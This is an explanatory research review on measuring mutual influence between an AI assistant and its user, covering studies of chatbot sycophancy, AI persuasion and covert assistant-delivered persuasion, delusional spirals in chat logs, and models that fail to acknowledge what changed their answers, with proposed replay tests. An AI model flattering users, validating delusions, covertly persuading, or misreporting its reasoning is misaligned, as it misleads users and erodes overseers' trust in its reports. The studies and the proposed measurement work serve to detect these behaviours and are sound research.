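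The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet it lowered the choices of people who leaned towards a high number by 0.11 standard deviations and raised those of people who leaned towards a low one by 0.10. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.) Without a chat, the gap between the two groups was about one standard deviation, so the chatbot shrank it by roughly a fifth. In a second analysis, which replaced the choice with the person's certainty in the three yes-or-no decisions, the gap shrank by 0.13 standard deviations instead of 0.22.

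Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen instead. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations favoured the user's leaning, and the gap stayed about the same as with no chat. So sycophancy did push people apart, but something else outweighed it in the ordinary chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people converged because the chatbot gave them information. On questions with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after the ordinary chat, and choices converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. They suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, like the user in the earlier example who knows about the automatic agreement and stops at 69%. People who used AI at least weekly converged more, which fits this explanation. But frequent users may differ from others in many ways, and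 the researchers did not vary what people expected.

People did badly in the number game but rather well here. One likely reason is that 38% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised opposed the user's leaning, while the confirming sequences in the game contained nothing that could correct a wrong guess. Participants also had little attachment to most of these decisions, which they had first seen only minutes before. The analyst, by contrast, has spent months on her forecast and has a professional stake in it.

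Convergence eases the worry about echo chambers, but it makes the council member's question harder to answer. If two analysts with opposite leanings move towards each other after talking to the same model, the model has probably moved them both, and so is partly responsible for their agreement with it and with each other.

### How far a chatbot can move people, and for how long

Someone who already agrees with a chatbot has little room to move towards its view. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 83 people, whose opinions shifted more after a chatbot opposed them than after one supported them, although they trusted the opposing chatbot less. Most researchers have therefore told the AI to argue for a position when testing how far it can shift a person's opinion.

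In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations across four experiments. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Over the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people about 14 points further than a chat about a non-political topic did. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them, managed about 8 points.

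The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a human's speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at noticing which persuaders made things up. A person who has adopted her assistant's view and feels she learned a lot hasn't necessarily heard good arguments.

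Most of the shift in people's views later disappears. In an earlier British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. But participants in these experiments averaged only about four conversations each, whereas the analyst hears from her assistant every working day.

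One field experiment spread the persuasion over weeks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly told some participants' assistants to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used the unmodified assistant and then had a single open argument about basic income with a chatbot at the end, which shifted their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a monthly basic income, those shifts would be 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

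This is partly because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people in the stealth group never saw basic income mentioned, and even the group whose assistants argued for it averaged only three conversations that mentioned it. Low exposure can't be the only reason, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter an argument was only 0.068. The arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open debate.

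The timing also favoured the open debate. The researchers measured its effect within minutes, but many people in the stealth group had last seen an argument days or weeks before. If the debate's effect faded as effects did in the British experiments, 0.36 would shrink to about 0.05 within several months, close to the stealth result. This comparison is rough because the issues and countries differ.

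The small stealth effect is less reassuring for the analyst because she brings up the minimum wage herself almost every day, and her assistant answers at length at her request. Her situation is closer to the open debate, repeated many times, except that nobody has told the assistant which side to take.

### What persuasion research offers as method

If the analyst grows more confident between January and June, she may have read a new study, talked to an employer or noticed which way her department was leaning. Persuasion researchers use random assignment to separate the assistant's influence from such causes. In the field experiment, researchers randomly chose whose assistant argued, so news about basic income reached all the groups alike. Conlon and Schwardmann randomised within each person, who made some decisions after a chat and others without one. Their design is especially relevant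 to a single pair because it doesn't need a second group of people.

Persuasion researchers also record people's views before the AI says anything. An experiment with random assignment doesn't need these prior ratings, but they make the estimate more precise and show whose views moved and in which direction. Without them, Cheng and colleagues could only compare their groups with each other after the conversations. The analyst would need a forecast she wrote down in January, before she saw the assistant's. Otherwise, she would be relying on her memory of what she used to think.

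A participant's answer can change even after a conversation about something else, because they have had time to think, have become tired, or have realised that the researchers are interested in change. A control conversation on a neutral topic accounts for this, but tests of shifts in models' own views often lacked one. Comparison with this control measures the effect of the whole conversation. To isolate the effect of the chatbot's agreement, researchers need to compare it with a neutral chatbot discussing the same topic, as in the three-week study.

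A delayed follow-up shows whether a change lasts. It also helps to rule out politeness, since people are unlikely to spend ten months giving the answer they think a researcher wants. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later.

None of these features shows whether the person was right to change their mind. A participant who is convinced by an accurate fact and one who gives in to many doubtful claims both count as persuaded. To tell them apart, researchers need a check such as fact-checking the arguments, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, or asking a question with a known answer.

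The experiments also leave long-term use largely untested. Outside the two studies that ran for weeks, participants typically had one to seven conversations of three to fifteen minutes each. The three-week study erased the chatbot's memory after each session, so no shared history could form, and its topics were personal. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign in their weekly surveys that the effect of persuasion grew, but their participants had only two or three relevant conversations in eight weeks, as many as the analyst can have in a day. Researchers have had to rely on transcripts to study people who use an assistant that heavily. They can use these to estimate how user and model influence each other, but they can't assign anyone to a different assistant.

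## Logs of long use

By June, the log of the analyst's work contains about 1,300 of her messages and the assistant's replies. Unlike most experiments, it covers months of work on a real memo that she had to deliver. The histories that Jain and colleagues collected from students covered two weeks. The log also keeps the messages in order, so a researcher can see who voiced an opinion first and what followed.

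A log doesn't show what the person thought before typing, or what they read and heard elsewhere. It also records only one course of events, so a researcher has to infer from the sequence of messages what would have happened otherwise.

### Why similar views don't prove influence

Social scientists studying friendship had this problem long before chatbots existed. Friends tend to behave alike, which may be because they influence each other or because similar people become friends (homophily). Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that observational data generally can't separate the two. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, the bridge may be collapsing, or the two may have become friends because they both love thrills.

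Suppose they became friends through a love of thrills, and a researcher can't observe this trait. Joey's jump on Monday is then a clue to both friends' tastes, and so to what Ian will do on Tuesday, even if Ian never hears about the jump. Accounting for Ian's past behaviour doesn't remove the problem, because that behaviour is only a partial guide to his tastes. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either.

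One-sided friendships can seem to show influence where there is none. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey, and some researchers had hoped to detect influence by looking for that difference. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on each other. The estimated effect of the named friend was still the larger one in about 77% of 5,000 runs, when it should have been larger in only about half.

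What the analyst already thought influenced what she asked, which database she connected and which conversations she continued. She and the assistant also share an environment, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes as a second source of confusion. If strong employment figures come out in April and both read them, both may become more confident without either persuading the other.

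A chatbot adds a further difficulty because its reply partly reflects what it has picked up about the user. Suppose the analyst is equally likely to start a conversation privately confident about jobs or not, and her state of mind doesn't change. A researcher labels each of her messages "confident" or "not confident", choosing "confident" 80% of the time when the analyst is confident and 20% when she isn't. The assistant picks up hints that the labels miss, so its replies sound confident 90% of the time when she is confident and 10% when she isn't. The replies have no effect on her.

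When her first message got the "confident" label, her next message gets it 78% of the time if the assistant's reply also sounded confident, and 38% of the time if it didn't. A researcher with only the labels would wrongly conclude that the assistant's replies had a large influence on her, when they had none.

Shalizi and Thomas suggest measuring the hidden trait if possible, and they describe a study that found a useful substitute. The study compared the apparent influence of a real contact with that of a third person who was similar for the same reasons but could not have had any influence. For a chatbot, a second model's reply that the user never saw could serve as the comparison. If her next message was more similar to the reply she read than to the unseen one, the difference would be better evidence of influence than the match alone.

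### Nineteen people and 390,447 messages

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used real chat logs to estimate how users and chatbots influenced each other. The logs contained 390,447 messages from 19 people who had developed delusional beliefs while using chatbots, an average of about 20,000 messages per person. Many believed that their chatbot was conscious or that they had made a great scientific discovery.

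*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines logs donated by people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, some through a support group and some after speaking to journalists. The logs contain 4,761 conversations with a median length of 14 messages, and most used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one marker of sycophancy, a broad measure because one of the markers is summarising what the user has said. In 37.5% of the messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

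A language model labelled a message as endorsing a delusion if the writer appeared to believe something impossible or highly implausible. It gave this label to 15.3% of the people's messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages. The higher figure for chatbots doesn't show who was leading, because a chatbot could be elaborating on what its user believed.

Mehta and colleagues therefore asked how well earlier messages predict later ones. A delusional message can affect what the other party says next, and it can also affect what its own author says next. With two parties, this gives four pathways. For a person's message number $t$, the statistical model is

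$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{delusional}) = \alpha + \beta_{\text{chatbot}}\,z_{\text{chatbot},t} + \beta_{\text{self}}\,z_{\text{self},t},$$

where $\alpha$ is the person's starting tendency and each $z$ is a running total of past delusional messages from one source. The total grows with each new delusional message and fades with each turn:

$$z_t = e^{-\lambda}\,(z_{t-1} + u_t).$$

Here $u_t$ is the number of delusional messages from that source since the person's last turn, and $\lambda$ sets how fast their effect fades. The effect halves every $\ln 2/\lambda$ turns, counting only the turns of whoever is being influenced. The chatbot's messages follow an equation of the same form.

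In the table, the effect on the next message is $\beta e^{-\lambda}$, calculated from the published estimates. The last column is the average influence along each pathway over the actual conversations. Both are in log-odds.

| Pathway | Strength ($\beta$) | Half-life in turns | Effect on the next message | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.26 | 0.24 |
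| Chatbot to human | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| Human to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that people have a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots have a weaker and longer-lasting effect on people. The contrast is smaller than the strengths suggest, because more than three quarters of the person's effect, which has a strength of 5.68, has faded by the time the chatbot replies. What remains multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by about 3.5. A delusional message from the chatbot multiplies the odds that the person's next message is delusional by about 1.7. The chatbot's effect becomes the larger one only at the third turn, when both are close to zero.

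One delusional message from a person shifts the chatbot by a total of about 1.6 over all later turns, while one from the chatbot shifts the person by about 0.9. The average influence on people was still higher than on chatbots because the chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages.

The researchers tested whether the chatbots influenced people at all by fitting a one-way model that left out the pathway from chatbot to human. This model had only three fewer parameters, but its log-likelihood was 1,494 lower, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. Averaged over the 180,921 human messages, however, the difference is only about 0.008 per message, so the chatbot's messages only slightly improve predictions based on a person's own history.

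The comparison may also have the problem in the minimum-wage example. A chatbot that reads its user's whole message may detect a growing conviction that a yes-or-no label doesn't capture, and its reply would then predict the user's next message without having caused it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that prediction over time is necessary for influence but doesn't prove it. They couldn't run an experiment instead, because inducing delusions in people would be unethical.

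The labels have errors too. When the labelling model marked a message as delusional, the majority of three human raters agreed about two thirds of the time for users' messages and three quarters of the time for chatbots' messages. The model also read the three preceding messages each time, so it may have labelled an ambiguous message delusional partly because the message before it was delusional. That would look like influence along any of the four pathways.

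The team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, which limits generalisation even more. If a chatbot had talked someone out of a strange idea early on, that log would probably be missing, so the sample favours conversations in which the two parties reinforced each other. Simulations had already shown that such spirals could happen. These logs suggest how spirals develop in people who experience them, but not how often an ordinary user would enter one.

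The running totals also reset to zero at the start of each conversation, so the estimates describe influence within a conversation, even though the logs cover months. They omit any effect that carries over from one conversation to the next, whether through the chatbot's memory or the person's own thinking.

### When a chatbot follows its own earlier words

The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average in these logs, at 1.09. It multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by at least 7.4 in about a quarter of the chatbots' messages. The human's influence on the chatbot was that strong in only 3% of them.

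If no earlier messages were delusional, a typical chatbot in this sample has an estimated 7% chance of endorsing a delusion in its next reply. If it did so once, in its previous reply, the chance is 17%. After a long unbroken run of such replies, which the user may have started, the chance is 81%, even if the user has stopped endorsing the delusion.

Agreement that looks like deference may instead be self-consistency. Suppose the analyst's assistant says in June that jobs are safe. It may be responding to her current opinion or repeating what it wrote in February. The log looks the same either way as long as her opinion stays the same. If she changes her mind, a deferential assistant would change its answer too, while a self-consistent one would keep defending the February forecast.

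The two can also combine, as when the assistant sticks to a draft that it first wrote to suit her. This needs a different remedy from deference to her current opinion, because telling the assistant to ignore her opinion would do little good if it is now sticking to its position because of the draft. Someone would have to remove the draft or ask a fresh instance.

Logs alone probably overstate self-consistency. A conversation about a theory of faster-than-light travel tends to stay on that theory, so one delusional reply follows another partly because the subject hasn't changed. Experiments can separate self-consistency from the effect of the subject by changing what the model sees of its own words. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models changed an initial answer less often when they could see it, but only if the answer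 was their own. The researchers ruled out simple copying and attributed the effect to a drive for self-consistency.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) introduces Turn Surgery, a method for longer exchanges. Researchers change one of the assistant's earlier turns, replay the user's recorded messages, and see whether the later replies change. Because the user's messages stay the same, any systematic difference comes from the assistant's words. A real user would have responded differently to the altered turn, so the method can't measure how the assistant affects the user.

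An assistant may not lose much by seeing less of what it said before. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reran real conversations with parts of the history removed, including the assistant's own replies, and the answers were often about as good. In mathematics problems spread over several turns, removing the earlier replies restored some of the lost accuracy. These tests measured answer quality, but a long collaboration on a memo may depend more on the assistant remembering what it wrote.

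### Large samples of single conversations

AI companies can study far more conversations than outside researchers, but they usually look at each one separately. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April of that year. After filtering for unique users, the company found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, for example about a job or a partner. An automatic grader counted a reply as sycophantic if Claude failed to push back, gave up its position when challenged, praised an idea more than it deserved, or avoided speaking frankly.

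Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Users pushed back more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% in other areas.

The doubling under pushback fits the experiments in which users argued with a model, but conversations with and without pushback differ in other ways. People rarely object to a reply that already takes their side, so the conversations with pushback are mostly ones in which Claude began by disagreeing. One of the behaviors the grader checks for, giving way under a challenge, can also happen only when the user pushes back. Some users pushed back by adding a lot of one-sided detail, and a few of those details may have justified a change of mind. Only a comparison with a counterfactual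 user would show how many of these changes were deference.

Anthropic then tested newer models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. It gave the newer model part of each conversation as if that model had written the replies. Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, so a sycophantic start makes it harder to change course. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training it had designed to reduce sycophancy. It has since released newer models.

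The analyst's assistant faces almost the same test whenever the company replaces its underlying model mid-project. A model that does well on the stress test should be better at reconsidering positions it inherits, although the test measures sycophancy in replies to personal questions, not in forecasts.

Anthropic also says the transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead of Claude. It proposes interviewing people after they receive advice. Because the company filtered for unique users, the sample can't show whether Claude becomes more agreeable as one person keeps coming back.

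In an earlier study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that conversations had actually misled people. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rated each conversation's "disempowerment potential", meaning its potential to lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

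About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to leave the user with false beliefs. This was usually because Claude validated what the user already believed, and seldom because it made things up. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. The true figure is probably higher, since the researchers could count only people who revealed this in the same conversation.

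Most conversations with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs belonged to groups in which the problem escalated. Users asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and users built further claims on it. This resembles the loop that Mehta and colleagues modelled. But a conversation that strayed far from reality is more likely to be rated severe, so the finding doesn't show how often one validating reply leads to escalation.

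The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the rise. New models came out at about that time, but the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. The researchers could not tell which of these was responsible.

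A trend like this can appear even if no individual changes. Hicke and Tomlinson (*Adopt ≠ Adapt*, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and compared them with random daily samples of all conversations. Individual users' messages became only 6% to 10% more complex, and their habits were mostly stable. Changes across the whole user base were about three times as large, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Heavy users differed from light users from early on, so they had not learned their behaviour through long use.

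If a company found that its assistant agreed more with long-standing users than with new ones, the assistant might have drifted towards their views, or the people it disagreed with might have left. Only records that follow the same people over time could distinguish these explanations, and even then a researcher would need to know why some people stopped using the assistant.

### Is there a public record of ordinary working pairs?

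As of December 2026, no public dataset appears to follow ordinary people and their AI assistants through months of work on questions of opinion or judgement. Several datasets partly fit this description.

WildChat has the most users, but Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, found that nearly 95% of its roughly 2.6 million users had a single conversation, and only 837 had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Researchers can put these users' conversations in order, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) does to study how the way people make requests develops. But WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, which Hicke and Tomlinson consider much less reliable than an account. They also found many near-identical prompts that seem to come from automated programs.

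Karnam and colleagues collected much better histories by asking 300 people to request their own ChatGPT data under European privacy law and donate it. The histories contain about 825,000 exchanges, and the average participant had been active for 714 days. That is long enough to study one person and the AI over time, but the donors used ChatGPT for many purposes, most often health and finance. The team doesn't share the histories and will delete them within three years of finishing the project.

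One of its measures, which comes close to measuring influence, is whether users took up the questions or suggestions at the end of ChatGPT's replies. The share of conversations in which users did so at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period, with most of the rise after the release of GPT-4o. This shows that ChatGPT increasingly set the direction of conversations, but not that users adopted its opinions, since a user can accept an offer to turn notes into a table without changing their mind about anything.

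The best public record of actual work comes from programmers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions, gathered over eight months from developers who agreed to publish their exchanges with coding agents. The developers corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent's work in about half of all turns, unlike the uncritical exchanges in the delusion logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier release of *SWE-chat* with a second source to cover 20,574 sessions between September 2024 and April 2026, but these are spread over 1,639 projects, an average of fewer than 13 sessions each.

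Long individual histories are rarer still. When *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) filtered a release of SWE-chat for developers with at least three suitable tasks, only 13 developers and 206 sessions remained. The filter removed sessions in which the agent only answered questions, which are the ones most likely to contain opinions. Developers can also run code to see whether it works, so an agent that deferred to a developer's mistaken idea would often cause a visible failure, whereas the analyst's forecast can go unchecked for years.

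Combining several datasets wouldn't necessarily produce a more typical picture. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven public datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. In a separate comparison of pairs of datasets, matching them on subject, task and length lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points. A pattern of influence in one dataset may therefore reflect how its conversations were gathered.

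None of these collections records what users thought but didn't type, which is the hidden trait in Shalizi and Thomas's argument. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) partly fills this gap by pairing real conversations with participants' reports of their thoughts. Researchers could use similar reports from the analyst to check whether she became confident before or after reading the assistant's reply.

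## Measurement designs for one user and one AI

A log doesn't record what the assistant would have told a different analyst, but anyone who has the log can edit a copy and put the same question to the model again. Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, describes the basic problem of clinical science, which is that a doctor sees only what happened under the treatment the patient had. An AI is easier to experiment on than a person because a researcher can give one copy of the model the history with the analyst's opinions and another copy the history without them, then compare the answers. Nobody can copy the analyst, so finding out whether her opinions changed takes other methods.

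Asking the assistant why it agrees with her would probably be of little use, though it would be simpler. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged a user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. One model trained to acknowledge such influence in its reasoning did so there with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final answers still scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

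As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full set of tests on one person and one AI in a real working collaboration. Researchers have tried most of the individual tests, usually in short exchanges and on questions with known answers.

### Records to make before the work starts

In the first week of January, the analyst writes down how likely she thinks it is that the wage rise will cause no job losses, along with forecasts on perhaps twenty other questions that may come up. A colleague asks the assistant the same questions several times each, in neutral wording and in new chats without memory. The colleague keeps both sets of answers, so the analyst and the assistant don't see each other's. Researchers have recorded people's views before persuasion experiments and models' views before debates, and the proposal here is to do both for one pair, months ahead.

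The analyst also keeps an evidence file that lists every document and argument bearing on the forecast, including arguments the assistant found, with the date and who supplied each one. The file contains no opinions. The analyst records the model version with each answer.

A pair that starts measuring in June can still question the current model without its history. Nothing can replace the analyst's missing January forecast.

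### A fresh instance with the evidence

In June the colleague gives the evidence file to a fresh instance of the assistant and asks it for a probability. If the fresh instance agrees with the analyst, the evidence is enough to explain the original assistant's agreement.

If it doesn't, the reason may be that it lacks something the assistant learned in conversation. For example, the assistant may have worked out in March that one study had counted seasonal workers twice, and this survives only as a line in a draft. A complete file prevents most of this problem, so a second person should search the log for missing arguments. Leaving out a good argument makes real agreement look like deference. Including a sentence such as "most people in my department think so" can make deference look like real agreement.

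The file may also be one-sided. To check this, someone who hasn't worked with the pair can search for relevant studies independently and give what they find to another fresh instance. If the two instances give different forecasts, the analyst's choice of material has affected the forecast.

The wording of the file should stay the same in every run. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* gave four small open models corrections to their wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B adopted the correction 60.7% of the time when it came as a reference note and 53.9% when it came after "I think". For Qwen3-8B the figures were 53.7% and 40.0%. If the analyst's records came as documents in one run and as her own claims in another, the comparison would mix the effect of her opinion with the effect of her credibility as a source.

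### Replaying an edited history

Replays can test what else in the history matters. The colleague makes copies of the log and edits each one differently:

- The first leaves out the analyst's opinions but keeps her evidence and requests.
- The second reverses her opinions.
- The third leaves out the passages in which the assistant agreed with her.
- The fourth replaces those passages with neutral text of equal length.

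The model reads each copy and answers the same question. It also reads the unedited log, because its answers vary from run to run.

Removing the user's opinion has worked as a way to detect sycophancy on single prompts. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used it to score sycophancy during training. Their first scoring method looked for features such as praise, but praise may be deserved. They therefore let the grading model request a fresh reply to the same prompt without any sign of the user's stance, and compare the judgements in the two replies. Removing or reversing the user's stance in this way throughout six months of real work is still a proposal.

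Another model could do much of the editing. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) describes a prototype in which a user types an instruction and Gemini 2.5 rewrites the whole chat history to follow it. The prototype is meant for tidying up conversations, and longer ones take more computation to rewrite. For measurement, a person would have to check that the edited log still contains the evidence. A separate model should also try to guess the analyst's opinion from the edited log, since a question like "how do we answer the critics?" reveals that opinion without stating it.

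Several teams have edited the assistant's side of a conversation, but they measured task performance, not opinions. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", in some runs repeating it to match the original reply's length. Across 264 conversations, the average score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the short replacement and by 0.068 with the long one, so the improvement did not come from shortening the conversation. An opinion test still needs this length control, because neutral text alone made some models more lenient in Jain and colleagues' study.

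*The Cost of Conversation* (November 2026) reported that deleting earlier replies raised accuracy on questions about videos in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Deletion also moves the later text forward. To rule out this shift as the cause of the gains, the researchers hid the replies from five open models while keeping everything else in its original position, and the gains remained.

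Replacing a long analysis with "Acknowledged" would also remove any good reasoning in it. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, one-sentence summaries worked better than an empty placeholder. A summary in the analyst's log could keep the assistant's reasons and leave out its verdict.

If the colleague edits only the analyst's messages, the log shows an assistant congratulating her on a view she never expressed, and the model may react to that mismatch. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can tell that someone has inserted text into their earlier turns. A sham edit, in which the colleague rewrites just as many messages without changing any opinion, would help detect such a reaction. If the forecast still shifts, the editing itself is having an effect. Alternatively, the model can write new replies after each reversed message. Those replies fit the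 reversed messages, but the analyst's later messages may no longer fit the replies. A result that holds under both methods would be more convincing than a result from either alone.

A single replay is weak evidence because the same edit can have different effects on different runs. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* took 60 edits that had made a large difference and ran each three times at the lowest randomness setting. Only 43 had the same kind of effect every time. Twenty runs of each version would be a reasonable start.

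If the assistant normally works from stored notes, the notes need the same edits. Bensal and colleagues found that such notes can keep a user's mistake but lose the correction, so replaying the full log could miss what influences the assistant.

### An unexplained change of mind and a sound correction

The next two tests add a message to the end of the history. In the first, the analyst writes that she now thinks jobs are at risk, and gives no reason. A good colleague would ask what had changed and perhaps shift their view a little, since she may have learned something. An assistant that adopts her new view as firmly as it held the old one has been deferring to her. Many researchers have tried similar pushback in short chats, but nobody seems to have tried it after months of real work. She should run the test in a copy of the history, so that a false statement doesn't enter the assistant's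 working memory.

An assistant could pass this test by never revising its view, so in the second test the colleague supplies a sound study, new to the pair, that points to job losses. The assistant should revise its view more in response to the study than in response to the change of mind alone. Claude Opus 5 might not, because in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* it accepted corrections from a reliable source only slightly more often than corrections from a user.

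The two tests belong together because fixing one problem can cause the other. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers when a user pushed back. On one set of fact-checking questions, the model gave in 33 percentage points less often but also accepted real evidence about 50 percentage points less often.

The colleague can use Atwell and colleagues' method to estimate how far the study should move the assistant. Suppose a fresh instance puts the chance of such a finding at 60% if the rise will reduce employment and 20% if it won't. The assistant should then divide its odds that it won't by three, which lowers its probability from 0.80 to 0.57. It doesn't matter whether the study later proves right, because the assistant can only judge the evidence available at the time.

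### What each history predicts

The table shows what to expect if the analyst and the assistant both say in June that jobs are safe. Each row describes a pure case. "Safe", "doubtful" and "at risk" are the assistant's forecasts for jobs. The fifth column covers both ways of editing the assistant's side of the log, with the analyst's own opinions left in.

| Why they agree | January records | Fresh instance with her evidence | Her opinions removed or reversed | Its earlier agreement removed or neutralised | She changes her mind without a reason | Sound correction |
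|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It thought so from the start | Both: safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Holds | Moves |
| Her evidence convinced it | It: doubtful; she: safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Holds | Moves |
| It overrates her opinion | It: doubtful; she: safe | Doubtful | Doubtful if removed, at risk if reversed | Safe | Follows her | Moves |
| It keeps to its earlier words | It: doubtful; she: safe | Doubtful | Safe | Doubtful | Holds | Moves little |
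| It persuaded her | It: safe; she: doubtful | Safe | Safe | Safe | Holds | Moves |
| She chose one-sided material | It: doubtful; she: safe | Safe, but doubtful with a balanced file | Safe | Safe | Holds | Moves |
| It is stubborn | Both: safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Holds | Holds |

Some rows differ in only one entry. Every test on the model gives the same result whether the assistant persuaded the analyst or the two agreed from the start, and only her January forecast distinguishes these cases. Only the balanced file can detect one-sided material, and only the correction can detect stubbornness.

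Deference and self-consistency can each hide the other's effect, so the colleague should run one more replay without the analyst's opinions or the assistant's old drafts. With only the opinions removed, the assistant may still follow its drafts, and with only the drafts removed, it may still follow her opinions. Guo and Cui used the same logic in their design for separating evidence from pressure.

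Another replay that attributes the analyst's opinions to an absent colleague would help show whether the assistant overrates her in particular or anyone who sounds confident.

### Splitting the change into parts

Most real cases will be mixtures, so amounts are more useful than labels. Suppose the colleague averages twenty runs of each version and gets these invented results:

| What the model reads | Probability that jobs are safe | Log-odds |
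|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| The question and the evidence file | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| The full history | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| The full history with her stance reversed | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The total move, from the first row to the third, is 2.23 before rounding. Evidence accounts for 0.85 of it, the step from the first row to the second. Reversing her stance changes the answer by 1.59, but that is the distance between a supporter and an opponent. The effect of her support compared with no opinion is half of it:

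$$S = \tfrac12\,(L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{reversed}}) = \tfrac12\,(1.39 + 0.20) \approx 0.79.$$

The remaining 0.59 comes from everything else in the history. Her stance therefore accounts for a little over a third of the move, about as much as the evidence does.

Halving the distance is valid only if her support raises the forecast as much as her opposition lowers it. In that case, a history without her opinions should give a probability of 0.64. We can test this with the first edited log. If it gave 0.75 instead, her support would add only 0.29 to the log-odds and her opposition would subtract 1.30.

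The calculation also assumes that the effects are additive, meaning that her opinion has the same effect whatever else the model reads. If so, a fresh instance that has read only the evidence file should move from 0.50 to 0.69 when the colleague adds her opinion. If it moves only to 0.55, her opinion has a larger effect inside a long shared history, and the size of each part depends on the order in which the colleague adds them.

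Part of the 0.59 could come from the assistant's tendency to stick to its own drafts, the length and tone of the history, or arguments missing from the file. Suppose we remove her opinions from the log, replace the assistant's agreement with neutral text, and get 0.55. About 0.39 of the 0.59 would then come from the assistant's earlier words. If it wrote those words to suit her, her total influence could be as high as 1.19.

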